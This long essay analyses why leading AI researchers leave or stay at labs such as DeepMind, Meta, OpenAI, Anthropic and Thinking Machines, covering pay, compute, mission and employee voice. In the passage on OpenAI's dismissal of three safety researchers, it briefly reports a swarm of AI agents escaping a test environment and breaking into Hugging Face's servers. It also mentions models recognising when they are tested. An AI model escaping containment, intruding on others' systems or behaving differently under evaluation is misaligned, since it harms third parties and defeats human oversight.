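Google DeepMind used to offer researchers something close to an academic career with far better equipment. It published much of its work, and its best-known projects included AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had tightened its publication rules, citing seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Some papers faced a six-month delay, and researchers often had to convince several members of staff that a paper deserved to be published. One scientist told the newspaper they could not imagine the lab now releasing the papers on the transformer, Google's most influential contribution to the field, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

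DeepMind also held back research to avoid commercial embarrassment. Researchers said the lab had withheld findings that made Google's models look weak, and others that exposed flaws in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing.

Google also organised the lab more tightly around its Gemini models. People who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, a former engineer told Nolan, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". In the year to July 2026, DeepMind moved most of the original AlphaFold authors to other work, the Financial Times reported. Some went to Gemini projects, but others stayed in science, working on genomics, enzyme design and nuclear fusion.

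It is less clear that these changes caused the departures that followed. Hurd's firm noticed that DeepMind began to do worse at competing for staff around the time it tightened its publication rules. But Meta began making its enormous offers only about two months after the Financial Times report, so pay could explain the timing just as well. Three current and two former employees gave Nolan several reasons for the departures: cash-heavy offers from rivals, shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they listed, low morale, and frustration with Google's position in the AI race.

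The destinations of those who left DeepMind also cast doubt on the idea that the turn to Gemini was mainly driving out scientists. In the year to August 2026, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, all of which are racing to build products. Zeki found that DeepMind was losing ground in language models and gaining it in robotics and machine learning for science, the opposite of what one would expect if that were so. Newcomers who accept the new rules may have replaced scientists who disliked them, but many of those who left specialised in areas central to Google's plans.

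Some of those who left Google may have wanted a lab that was better at building products. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that current and former employees described Google as bureaucratic and averse to risk. Noam Shazeer, who left for OpenAI in June 2026, had quit Google once before because it was slow to turn his chatbot into a product. In August, before Google released Gemini 4, Fortune (2026) reported that Google's planned flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed two release dates. Such delays might frustrate an engineer who wants to see her work in use as much as a ban on publishing frustrates a scientist.

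John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic the same week that Shazeer left. Neither had publicly explained his decision when Kahn wrote about them. Kahn, who had interviewed Jumper many times, doubted that he would have gone unless he saw a better scientific opportunity. That is an informed guess, but Jumper could also expect to become very rich at Anthropic.

Losing the people who care most about science could harm a lab more than one would expect from the number who leave. *Taste for Science, Academic Boundary Spanning and Inventive Performance*, which matched a survey of industrial researchers with their patents, found that those motivated by intellectual challenge, independence and contributing to society produced more original and influential inventions.

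### Yann LeCun's departure from Meta

Yann LeCun joined Meta in 2013 to found its research laboratory, FAIR, and later became its chief AI scientist. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving to continue his research on "Advanced Machine Intelligence" at a start-up that would partner with Meta, according to Engadget's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist is leaving the company after 12 years*. He wanted to build systems that understand the physical world, remember what they have learned and plan complex actions.

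LeCun had long argued that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Meta's Llama, could not achieve this, but Meta was staking its future on them. In January 2026, in remarks that The Decoder reported, he called the models "a dead end when it comes to superintelligence" and said that some people at Meta, perhaps including Alexandr Wang, would prefer him not to say so. He said his integrity as a scientist didn't allow him to keep quiet. He also complained that Meta's product teams had ignored FAIR's new ideas in favour of safe, proven ones, and that staying had become "politically difficult".

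Meta's hiring campaign had weakened LeCun's position. After the reorganisation he reported to Wang, and Meta's October 2025 layoffs fell disproportionately on FAIR, according to Storyboard18. Wang's new lab meant less influence and a narrower choice of research for LeCun and his colleagues, although Zuckerberg had told Lessin that researchers liked the "clean slate" of a new lab. Meta's enormous supply of chips was not enough to keep LeCun, presumably because other people decided how to use most of them.

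LeCun's account of the technical disagreement is convincing, since he had argued the same thing in public for years and then founded a company to act on it. His case is less useful as a test of whether researchers will give up money for freedom, because few who disagree with their employer could find investors as quickly as he did. Smith (2025) reported that LeCun was in talks to raise funds at a valuation of about $3.5 billion less than a month after he announced his departure. He had also won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and was a professor at New York University.

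### Freedom without enough chips

Researchers who found a start-up gain control over their work but may struggle to get the computing power they need. Kahn and Goldman (2026) suggested in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that this difficulty might help explain why Thinking Machines Lab was losing people. Large labs buy so many chips that Nvidia, the main supplier, treats them as priority customers, and Google designs its own. But a start-up with few customers can use nearly all its chips for research.

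Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion in July 2025, when it had roughly 50 employees. Half of that would rent about 28,500 chips for two years at $2 an hour each, or 570 per employee. That is plenty for small experiments, but a much larger company could use several times the start-up's total in one training run. So a researcher might leave a start-up for a big lab even if the lab had fewer chips per employee.

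Kahn and Goldman offered this only as a possibility. A former OpenAI researcher who knew people at Thinking Machines told them that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise". The researcher also said the start-up's unclear product plans had frustrated some employees. Three of those who returned to OpenAI joined its product side instead of its research division, which may mean they wanted a clearer practical goal more than they wanted freedom or chips.

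### Where money should and shouldn't work

If working conditions decide where researchers go, a modest raise should move someone between two labs with similar chips, colleagues and freedom, but a lab with worse conditions would have to pay far more. Meta offered some people ten times their existing pay, which may suggest that those people doubted its prospects after Llama 4, though Meta also had to compensate them for the equity they would lose by leaving.

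If computing power, colleagues and research freedom decide where researchers work, departures should follow changes in the work itself, such as a cancelled project or the loss of a close collaborator. The people most affected should leave first, and retention grants should do little to keep them. A lab that restores a team's chips or lets it publish again should keep more people than one that spends the same amount on bonuses.

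This view also differs from the argument about mission. A researcher who cares most about her own work should be willing to join a lab whose aims she dislikes if it gives her better colleagues and more chips, and to leave a lab she admires if it stops supporting her project. The view is harder to separate from the argument about pay, because good conditions help a researcher produce results that raise her pay later. Meta's recruits offer a fairly clear test, since many had large sums still to vest. If this view is right, those who got the computing power and independence they came for would have stayed, and the rest would have left even if it meant forfeiting much of their promised pay.

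## The case that a say in the company's decisions matters

Yann LeCun left Meta after losing influence over what it worked on. Researchers who dislike their lab's plans can also stay and argue, both about their own projects and about wider decisions, such as when to release a model, whether to sell to armed forces and how much to spend on safety. If having such a say matters a great deal to researchers, a lab that listens should keep people whom its rivals would pay more, but lose them if it stops listening.

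### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, its members or customers can leave, which he called exit, or press it to change, which he called voice. He had wondered why Nigeria's state railway remained so bad when lorries were taking its business. He concluded that public money covered the railway's losses, while its best critics, the customers who cared most about good service, had switched to lorries instead of complaining.

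A lab can become less likely to change when its critics leave. Suppose 60 of its 100 researchers want longer tests before each release. If the 25 who feel most strongly leave for a more cautious rival, and the lab replaces them with people who are happy with the schedule, only 35 of the 100 will want longer tests.

Hirschman thought that people who are loyal to an organisation try to improve it before they give up on it. But managers listen more carefully to a loyal member if they believe she might still leave. Top AI researchers can threaten to leave because they are scarce and rivals want them. Unvested equity weakens that threat by making it expensive to leave.

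A researcher's threat to resign over a decision is believable if

*d* > *U* − *R*

Here *d* is what getting her way is worth to her, *U* is the equity she would forfeit, and *R* is what a new employer would pay to make up for it. The hypothetical researcher with a $100 million package has $45 million in unvested shares after two years. If a rival would replace them all, she can threaten to leave over a minor dispute. If she would only move to a non-profit that pays the same salary but offers no shares, getting her way has to be worth more than $45 million to her before she can make that threat.

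Meta's offers therefore gave researchers more leverage over their employers in 2025, but mainly in disputes they could resolve by moving to another large lab. Moving would not help a researcher who thinks all the labs are going too fast.

A researcher's threat to leave also works only if the lab would lose more from her departure than from giving in. If losing her would cost the lab $60 million and the product delay she wants would cost $500 million, it will let her go. But it would give in to ten such researchers acting together, because losing them all would cost $600 million.

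### The revolt at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff made a collective threat of this kind in November 2023. On 17 November the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Greg Brockman, who had quit in protest. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman, also signed. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of those four directors left the board.

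OpenAI's employees had no vote on who ran the company. Their threat to quit was believable because Microsoft had offered all of them jobs, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, had promised to match their pay.

They also had a financial reason to sign. Investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. An employee with shares worth $3 million at that price could have hoped to sell some of them within months. If most of her colleagues had left, the shares might have been worth very little. She therefore had good reason to sign whether she admired Altman, distrusted the board or just wanted to sell. The sale went ahead after Altman returned.

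Signing also became less risky for each person as more colleagues signed, and anyone who refused would have stood out. The revolt is strong evidence that a lab's staff can defeat its board when they act together, but weak evidence of what they wanted. It also shows that staff don't always use their influence in favour of caution. OpenAI had justified non-profit control by citing safety concerns, as Fan and Nguyen note in a law review article on AI start-ups, but the employees sided with management against the board that was supposed to restrain it.

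In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to help the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. No share sale depended on the outcome, so the protest is better evidence that technology workers care about such decisions for reasons other than money. But signing a petition carried little risk, and very few employees resigned.

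### Jan Leike and OpenAI's exit agreements

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 after arguing with its leaders for some time. He and Sutskever, who left just before him, had run its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 OpenAI had promised the team's work a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. When he resigned, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

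Leike joined Anthropic less than two weeks later. His resignation also supports the views that computing power and mission decide where people work, since he complained about a shortage of chips and moved to a lab known for its concern with safety. But he had first tried to change OpenAI's priorities and left when he failed, as Hirschman would expect of a loyal member. It is less clear whether he gave up money, because nobody has published what he forfeited at OpenAI. Anthropic was valued at less than $20 billion at the time and its shares have since risen many times over, so the move may well have made him richer, though he couldn't have counted on that.

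Hirschman saw that leaving doesn't always protect people from an organisation's failures. Parents who move their child to a private school still live among people whom the public schools have taught badly. Similarly, a researcher who fears that her lab will cause a catastrophe is in just as much danger after she resigns. She may stay to prevent something worse, or leave and criticise the lab, as Leike did.

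OpenAI had made it risky for former employees to criticise the company. In the week that Leike resigned, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage it or reveal the promise itself. Those who refused could lose their vested equity. Under OpenAI's terms, the hypothetical researcher who left after two years would have lost $45 million in unvested shares on leaving, and speaking out would have put another $45 million in vested shares at risk. Piper later published company documents that also gave OpenAI broad power to exclude former employees from share sales.

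Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal is unusually clear evidence of how much he valued the freedom to speak, because he believed he was giving up the money and had no rival's offer to make up for it.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and hadn't known about it, though Piper found his signature on incorporation papers that gave the company such powers. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from the promise. Kokotajlo kept his shares. The clause could do harm without ever being enforced, because people who kept quiet for fear of losing their shares gave OpenAI no reason to act.

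### Jacob Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote on X that the people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". His post had more than 115 million views when he spoke to Axios a day or so later. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) said he had spent three years at the lab, but Coxon told Axios he had been there for only four months. The three years may include his previous job at OpenAI, which MPR News mentioned in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

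He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity was due to vest. The size of his grant isn't public, but if it was worth $20 million over four years, an eighth of it, or $2.5 million, would have vested after six months. He could have collected that in November, the month Anthropic listed, and then published the same warning.

Money can't easily explain why Coxon didn't wait. He said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", so giving up the shares made his warning more believable. His supporters made the same point, while others wondered whether he had personal reasons for leaving, according to Ynet's *Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI shaken by billion-dollar pay, exits and fears*. He still owned equity in OpenAI, so a warning that hurt only Anthropic might have benefited him. But he warned about the whole industry, and would have lost money if he had scared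 investors away from AI companies.

Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he put something ahead of money, but little evidence of whether Anthropic listened to its staff. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would force labs to cut corners later, and worried that models had begun to recognise when people were testing them. Anthropic could do little about the race by itself, however carefully it listened to him, and he could not have escaped the race by joining a rival.

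Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger said this publicly without resigning. Employees who see a senior colleague criticize the company may feel safer raising their own concerns, though a company can tolerate criticism without acting on it.

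### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI told the newspaper that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", but did not say what the information was or who had received it.

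The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups with a different account. Korbak wrote on X that the company had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job.

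Balesni had been working with people at other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

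Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the three shared and which rules applied. Both may be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing honest safety work, and a company can enforce its rules more strictly against people who cause it trouble. The case also differs from Hubinger's because he gave an opinion, while OpenAI accused its researchers of disclosing information, and a company has more legitimate reason to restrict disclosures than opinions.

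The three said in their letter that they feared OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly. That could happen even if OpenAI was right about the breach. A colleague with $45 million in unvested shares, who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong, has good reason to tell outside evaluators less than she is allowed to. Hirschman's unhappy member chooses when to leave and can line up another job first, but a dismissed employee usually forfeits her unvested equity, perhaps before any rival has agreed to replace it.

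### Votes for Anthropic's employees

Employees who can vote on a decision don't have to threaten to resign over it. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it announced a new share class, Class E, for all its employees except the seven co-founders. The shares carry no claim on profits or assets. On the cover of the filing, Anthropic describes their holders as "entitled to vote only on certain limited matters".

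Employees can't use their ordinary Class A shares to outvote the founders. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the general vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). All the Class A shares together have the other 49.9%. Class A holders decide the outcome only if most of the founders can't agree, in which case the Class F vote follows the Class A vote.

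The general vote fills three of the seven board seats, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, fills the other four. Class E seems to be connected with this trust. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the employees' votes as covering "specified protections". Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. If that power comes from Class E, the employees can prevent the founders from overruling the trust by refusing their support.

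Investors had a similar power under the trust's original design, which let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Shortly before the listing, loops, a writer on the forum LessWrong, found no such override in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust's agreement, which is not public (*Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026). Giving employees part of this power would make them harder to ignore in a dispute over who controls the company.

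Employees might not use it to protect the trust, though. Suppose the trust's appointed directors wanted to delay a model, and the share price fell by a quarter. The average employee, with a stake of more than $40 million, would lose over $10 million on paper. If the founders then asked staff to help overrule the trust, they would face much the same choice as OpenAI's employees did in 2023, when supporting management was also in their financial interest.

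A vote on the trust's powers also gives little say in everyday decisions. Popular AI notes that the trust itself has no authority over Anthropic's day-to-day management or strategy. An employee who objects to a release date or a military contract would probably still have to persuade her managers or threaten to leave.

Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2021, joined the board of its non-profit and its Safety and Security Committee in 2026. When he was appointed, he warned that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to protect people adequately against losing control of AI, Ynet reported. He can raise concerns that employees may be afraid to raise, but he doesn't represent them and they can't remove him. Fan and Nguyen want the law to require AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee. This would also strengthen oversight without giving employees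 a vote.

### Whether wealth frees people to speak or keeps them quiet

High pay could make a researcher either more or less willing to speak out. Someone who never needs another salary can risk annoying her employer, but someone who will receive tens of millions of dollars by keeping her job has a strong reason to avoid trouble. The table shows how the balance between these two effects changes for the hypothetical researcher, assuming that the share price stays the same and that her lab would dismiss her for speaking out.

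| Time in the job | Received so far, before tax | Shares still to vest | Unvested shares as a multiple of what she has received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months | $8.5 million | $90 million | 10.6 |
| 1 year | $31 million | $67.5 million | 2.2 |
| 2 years | $54 million | $45 million | 0.8 |
| 3 years | $77 million | $22.5 million | 0.3 |
| 4 years | $100 million | None | 0 |

She risks losing more than ten times what she has received if she speaks out after eleven months, but less than a third of that amount if she waits until the end of her third year. The money could therefore discourage her from speaking at first and make it easier later. Her lab can reverse this with a retention grant. Another $60 million in shares after three years would leave her with $82.5 million still to vest, more than she has received so far.

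Even vested shares don't completely free her to criticize the company until she can sell them. When Anthropic listed, an employee with $40 million in shares could sell only $4 million worth on the first day. The value of the other $36 million still depended on the share price, which her criticism might lower.

An open letter from June 2024 gives some support to the view that people with more to lose speak out less. In it, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns in public. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, while five of the seven former OpenAI employees gave their names. But anonymity protects a career as well as equity, and one current Google DeepMind employee, Neel Nanda, signed by name.

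Comparing rich critics with poorer ones wouldn't settle the question, because employees who have been at a lab for years tend to own more shares and have also seen more decisions that might worry them. Axios pointed out that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably vested their stock. Wealth may have freed them to leave, they may have waited for the money, or they may have needed years to lose faith in their employers.

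A more informative test would follow the same people before and after a date that changed their finances but not their work. If wealth frees people to speak, Anthropic's staff should become more critical once they can sell most of their shares. If unvested equity keeps them quiet, those with a large block about to vest should say less than equally rich colleagues with little left to vest, and resignations in protest should be most common just after vesting dates.

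Another comparison is possible because OpenAI abolished its vesting cliff in December 2025. Researchers who joined just before and after the change did similar work, but the earlier group may have had to stay for six months before owning any shares. If fear of losing equity keeps people quiet, the later group should have objected more often in its first six months. The comparison would need to include objections made inside the company as well as public ones, because a researcher who changes her manager's mind has no reason to resign or post about it.

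## Who accepted, who refused and who left again

Meta's 2025 campaign comes closest to testing these explanations, because one company made very large offers to people at several labs within a few weeks. Nobody has published a full list of who received offers. Press reports, a leaked memo and executives' remarks show fairly well who accepted, but much less clearly who refused.

### Meta's approaches and its recruits

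Zuckerberg did much of the recruiting himself. *Meta's recruiting blitz claims three OpenAI researchers* (Loizos, 2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that he sent WhatsApp messages to hundreds of people. By August 2025, Meta had approached more than 100 people at OpenAI alone. ACS, the Australian computing society, relayed a report that at least ten OpenAI staff had received "staggeringly high offers".

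On 30 June Zuckerberg named 11 recruits in a memo to staff, which Fortune (2025) published in full. Seven came from OpenAI: Trapit Bansal, Shuchao Bi, Huiwen Chang, Ji Lin, Hongyu Ren, Jiahui Yu and Shengjia Zhao. Jack Rae and Pei Sun came from Google DeepMind, Joel Pobar from Anthropic, and Johan Schalkwyk from Sesame, a start-up that makes voice assistants. The memo did not include Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai of OpenAI's Zurich office, whose move Reuters had reported a few days earlier in *Meta hires three OpenAI researchers, WSJ reports* (2025). They bring the total to 14 researchers, the same number that Palazzolo and Huang counted in *What Zuckerberg’s New AI Team is Good At*.

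Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung also left OpenAI for Meta that summer, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Reuters (2025) listed Ruoming Pang from Apple and Daniel Gross, former chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, among Meta's recruits. The table gives minimum figures because some recruits were never reported.

| Employer | Known approaches | Known moves to Meta |
|---|---|---|
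| OpenAI | More than 100 by August 2025 | 12 in summer 2025 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | More than a dozen, out of about 50 employees | None by August 2025, Andrew Tulloch that October, five founding members in spring 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | No figure | At least 2 in summer 2025 |
| Anthropic | No figure | At least 2 in summer 2025 |
| Apple, Safe Superintelligence and Sesame | No figure | At least 1 each in summer 2025 |

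About one in eight of the people Meta approached at OpenAI is known to have joined, but the share who accepted firm offers may be much higher, because an approach may be no more than a message. Suppose a company writes to 100 researchers, 85 don't reply or lose interest, and 12 of the 15 who receive firm offers accept. The company has hired 12% of the people it approached and 80% of those it made offers to. Nobody has published the number of firm offers Meta made, so its acceptance rate could be near either figure or anywhere in between.

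Mark Chen of OpenAI later said in a podcast interview, which Fortune (2025) covered that December, that Meta had tried to recruit half of his direct reports and that all of them had declined. He said this happened before Meta had hired anyone from OpenAI. He added that a company with about $10 billion a year to spend on talent was bound to hire someone, and that Zuckerberg had personally delivered soup to people he wanted to hire. Chen had good reason to stress the refusals, but his claim is specific and fits the other evidence. None of the 12 known recruits was a household name at OpenAI, though several had led teams or helped to create its main models.

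### Why most of the recruits came from OpenAI

*Meta is trying to win the AI race with money* (Field, 2025) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind lost far fewer people to Meta than OpenAI did. People in the industry told Field that AI was full of true believers, but that those at OpenAI had less reason to stay. One source said that Altman's dismissal and return, the changes in governance and the dispute over exit agreements had left staff "less anchored to the institution itself". This supports the view that mission matters, since OpenAI's staff were easier to hire once they had begun to doubt their employer.

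There are two more mundane explanations. OpenAI was larger than Anthropic, so it had more people to lose. It also employed the people Meta most needed. Meta had not yet released a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. In his memo, Zuckerberg credits six of the seven recruits from OpenAI with work on its reasoning models, and both recruits from DeepMind with work on reasoning for Gemini. A company looking for that experience would have recruited mainly from OpenAI even if every lab's staff had been equally loyal.

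Researchers who refused have said little in public about why. One engineer told Field that Meta's recruiters had written to him for months. Meta was then offering between $1 million and $1.4 million a year for many AI jobs, and he suspected that much of that pay depended on subjective performance ratings. He had also heard that Meta's engineers were working around the clock, and he would not accept that for a few hundred thousand dollars more. His refusal fits the argument about working conditions, but he turned down only a modest raise.

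Another source told Field that at least a few hundred top researchers and engineers were "post-money", meaning they could retire and would move only for a leader or a vision they believed in. If that is right, the group included many of the 50 to 70 people Zuckerberg wanted. He seems to have known that pay would not be enough for them. He told candidates they would never have to worry about running out of resources, ACS reported, at a time when some OpenAI staff wanted more computing power. Some recruits may therefore have joined for the computing power as well as the money.

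### Refusals that didn't last

OpenAI complained that some of the offers to its staff expired within a few hours, Field reported. Someone who refused under that pressure may only have wanted more time. Matt Deitke refused Meta until it doubled its offer.

Thinking Machines Lab shows how quickly such counts go out of date. At the start of August 2025, Jin and Hagey reported that Tulloch had turned Meta down and that none of his colleagues had left either, which looked as if loyalty had outweighed money. Tulloch joined Meta two months later. Five of the start-up's founding members followed in the spring of 2026, according to TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*. It isn't known whether Meta raised its offers or the start-up's prospects had changed, so their moves don't prove that anyone can be hired for enough money. But a count of refusals in August would have overstated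 how committed they were to the start-up.

The campaign succeeded as a recruiting drive. Zuckerberg wanted to build a team of 50, and TBD Lab had about that many members by September 2025, though his memo shows he planned to draw some of them from Meta's existing staff. Most of the people he approached stayed where they were, but he could fill the team without them. The offers were also large enough to win over people with good jobs at the leading lab of the time, which Meta's earlier offers of $2 million a year had failed to do.

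### The first departures

Some recruits left almost at once. At least three researchers resigned from Meta's new division within two months, and two of them returned to OpenAI after less than a month, Gizmodo reported. Gizmodo also cited a Business Insider count of at least eight departures, including engineers and a senior product leader. Some of those who left had been at Meta for years. A Meta spokesperson said it was normal for some people to decide to stay in their current jobs during intense recruiting.

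Meta's count was much lower. The Verge's *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* reported that, according to Meta, only one active member of TBD Lab, Ethan Knight, had left. Two others whom the press had counted, Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal, had never started work there. The counts differ mainly because Meta Superintelligence Labs employed thousands of people and TBD Lab a few dozen. The narrower definition favored Meta, but it is the right one for judging the best-paid recruits. By that definition, one of about 50 people had left in two months.

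Meta nearly lost a more important recruit, Zhao, who had helped to create ChatGPT. He threatened to return to OpenAI within days of joining Meta, and even signed OpenAI's employment papers, according to Murphy, Criddle and Hammond (2025), in *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave*. Shortly afterwards Meta gave him the title of chief AI scientist, four people told the reporters. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said Zhao had co-founded the lab and been one of its leaders from the start. The Decoder (2025) pointed out that this doesn't contradict the reporters' account.

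Zhao's threat was believable because he had another job ready, and he seems to have benefited from making the threat. Meta had already offered him enough to join, and the only known addition after his threat was a title that suggested more authority over the research. This is some evidence that leading researchers want a say in the research as well as money, though Meta may also have raised his pay.

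### Andrew Tulloch and Jiahui Yu

Tulloch had worked at Meta for 11 years before he left for OpenAI in 2023, TNW reports, and at OpenAI he helped train GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3. On 9 September 2026, eleven months after Tulloch returned to Meta, Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that he was leaving again. A person briefed on the matter said Tulloch had delayed leaving until Meta launched its Muse models and assistant, which it did the day before the report.

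The Wall Street Journal reported a day later that Tulloch was joining Anthropic. Neither company had confirmed this when TNW wrote about it, and his website still listed him at TBD Lab. No outlet gave a reason for the move. Anthropic reportedly paid more than any other lab by then and was about to list its shares, so he may have left for a better offer, but he may equally have preferred its aims or research.

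The offer Tulloch refused in 2025 was to run for at least six years. If the one he accepted had the same length and paid out evenly, he would have earned about 15% of it when he left after eleven months. He would have given up the rest, unless his next employer agreed to make up for some of it. A contract meant to keep him into the 2030s would have kept him for less than a year. His actual terms are secret, though, and he may have negotiated a much shorter deal.

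Yu left Meta in August 2026 after about 14 months. Before that, he had co-led Google's work on Gemini models that handle images as well as text, then led OpenAI's perception team and helped create GPT-4o and o3.

If Yu's shares vested on the usual schedule, he left after the one-year cliff, as one would expect of someone who cares about pay. Tulloch's timing doesn't fit that explanation unless his shares vested from the start or Anthropic replaced them. Neither man has given his reasons, and two departures are too few to show how much pay matters.

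At least one of the 11 people in Zuckerberg's memo, Yu, had left by late 2026. The number may be higher, because reporters follow only the best-known researchers and rarely write about those who stay. Alexandr Wang, the most expensive recruit if one counts the whole Scale AI investment, was still leading TBD Lab when Tulloch left it.

### The founders of Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines lost people to OpenAI as well as to Meta. In January 2026, two of its co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team. Researcher Lia Guy went to OpenAI the same week.

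Kahn and Goldman report two versions of Zoph's exit. Mira Murati told her staff that she had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, wrote in a memo that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he was considering leaving, and that she fired him on the Wednesday. Simo said that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns and that it had been working on the hires for several weeks. If Murati's version is right, Zoph's move is weak evidence of what attracts researchers, because he had lost his job.

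Money probably mattered more for the others. A former OpenAI researcher with contacts at Thinking Machines said that people were getting "insane packages" to return. The same person suggested that Simo saw a chance to damage the start-up's fundraising, because investors dislike it when founders leave. Thinking Machines was then reportedly trying to raise money at a valuation of $50 billion, four times the previous one. The suggestion about Simo's motive is one anonymous person's opinion, but it is plausible. If it is right, OpenAI was paying partly to weaken a rival.

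OpenAI didn't keep either co-founder for long. Axios reported that Zoph left again in June without public explanation. Metz joined Meta Superintelligence Labs in August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). OpenAI had abolished its vesting cliff a month before they returned, which may have made leaving easier. On standard terms, Zoph would have kept about five months' worth of shares and Metz about seven, while a twelve-month cliff would have left them with none.

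Lilian Weng, the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, gave a clearer reason than most. In July 2026 she said that being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused job, Axios reported. Days later The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI systems to develop better ones. Her explanation fits the argument about working conditions, though she cited the strain of running a company, which chips and research freedom can't relieve. Nothing is known about what OpenAI offered her.

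At least 11 people, including Tulloch and the five founding members who went to Meta, moved from Thinking Machines to Meta or OpenAI between October 2025 and July 2026. The company had roughly 50 employees when Zuckerberg first approached them. Four of its founders left even though they owned large stakes in a start-up that investors valued at $12 billion and had a great deal of say in its decisions.

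### Google's losses in 2026

Google DeepMind had few known losses to Meta in the summer of 2025, but in 2026 it lost some of its most famous people. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer moved to OpenAI and John Jumper to Anthropic within two days of each other. Nolan reports that two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him to Anthropic. This fits the idea that researchers move to stay with people they work well with, though Anthropic may simply have made all three good offers.

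In August Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years to start a company called Discovery Loop. Three other senior researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, went with him. The same afternoon Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, said he would hand over the daily running of the lab and become its chairman. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, had left earlier in the year to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up now worth $5.1 billion.

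Competing pay offers don't easily explain why founders like Dean and Silver left, because no rival hired them. A founder controls the research and gets a large stake in its results, so the choice could reflect a wish for freedom or a hope of greater wealth. DeepMind employees gave Nolan reasons for the departures in general, not for Dean's in particular.

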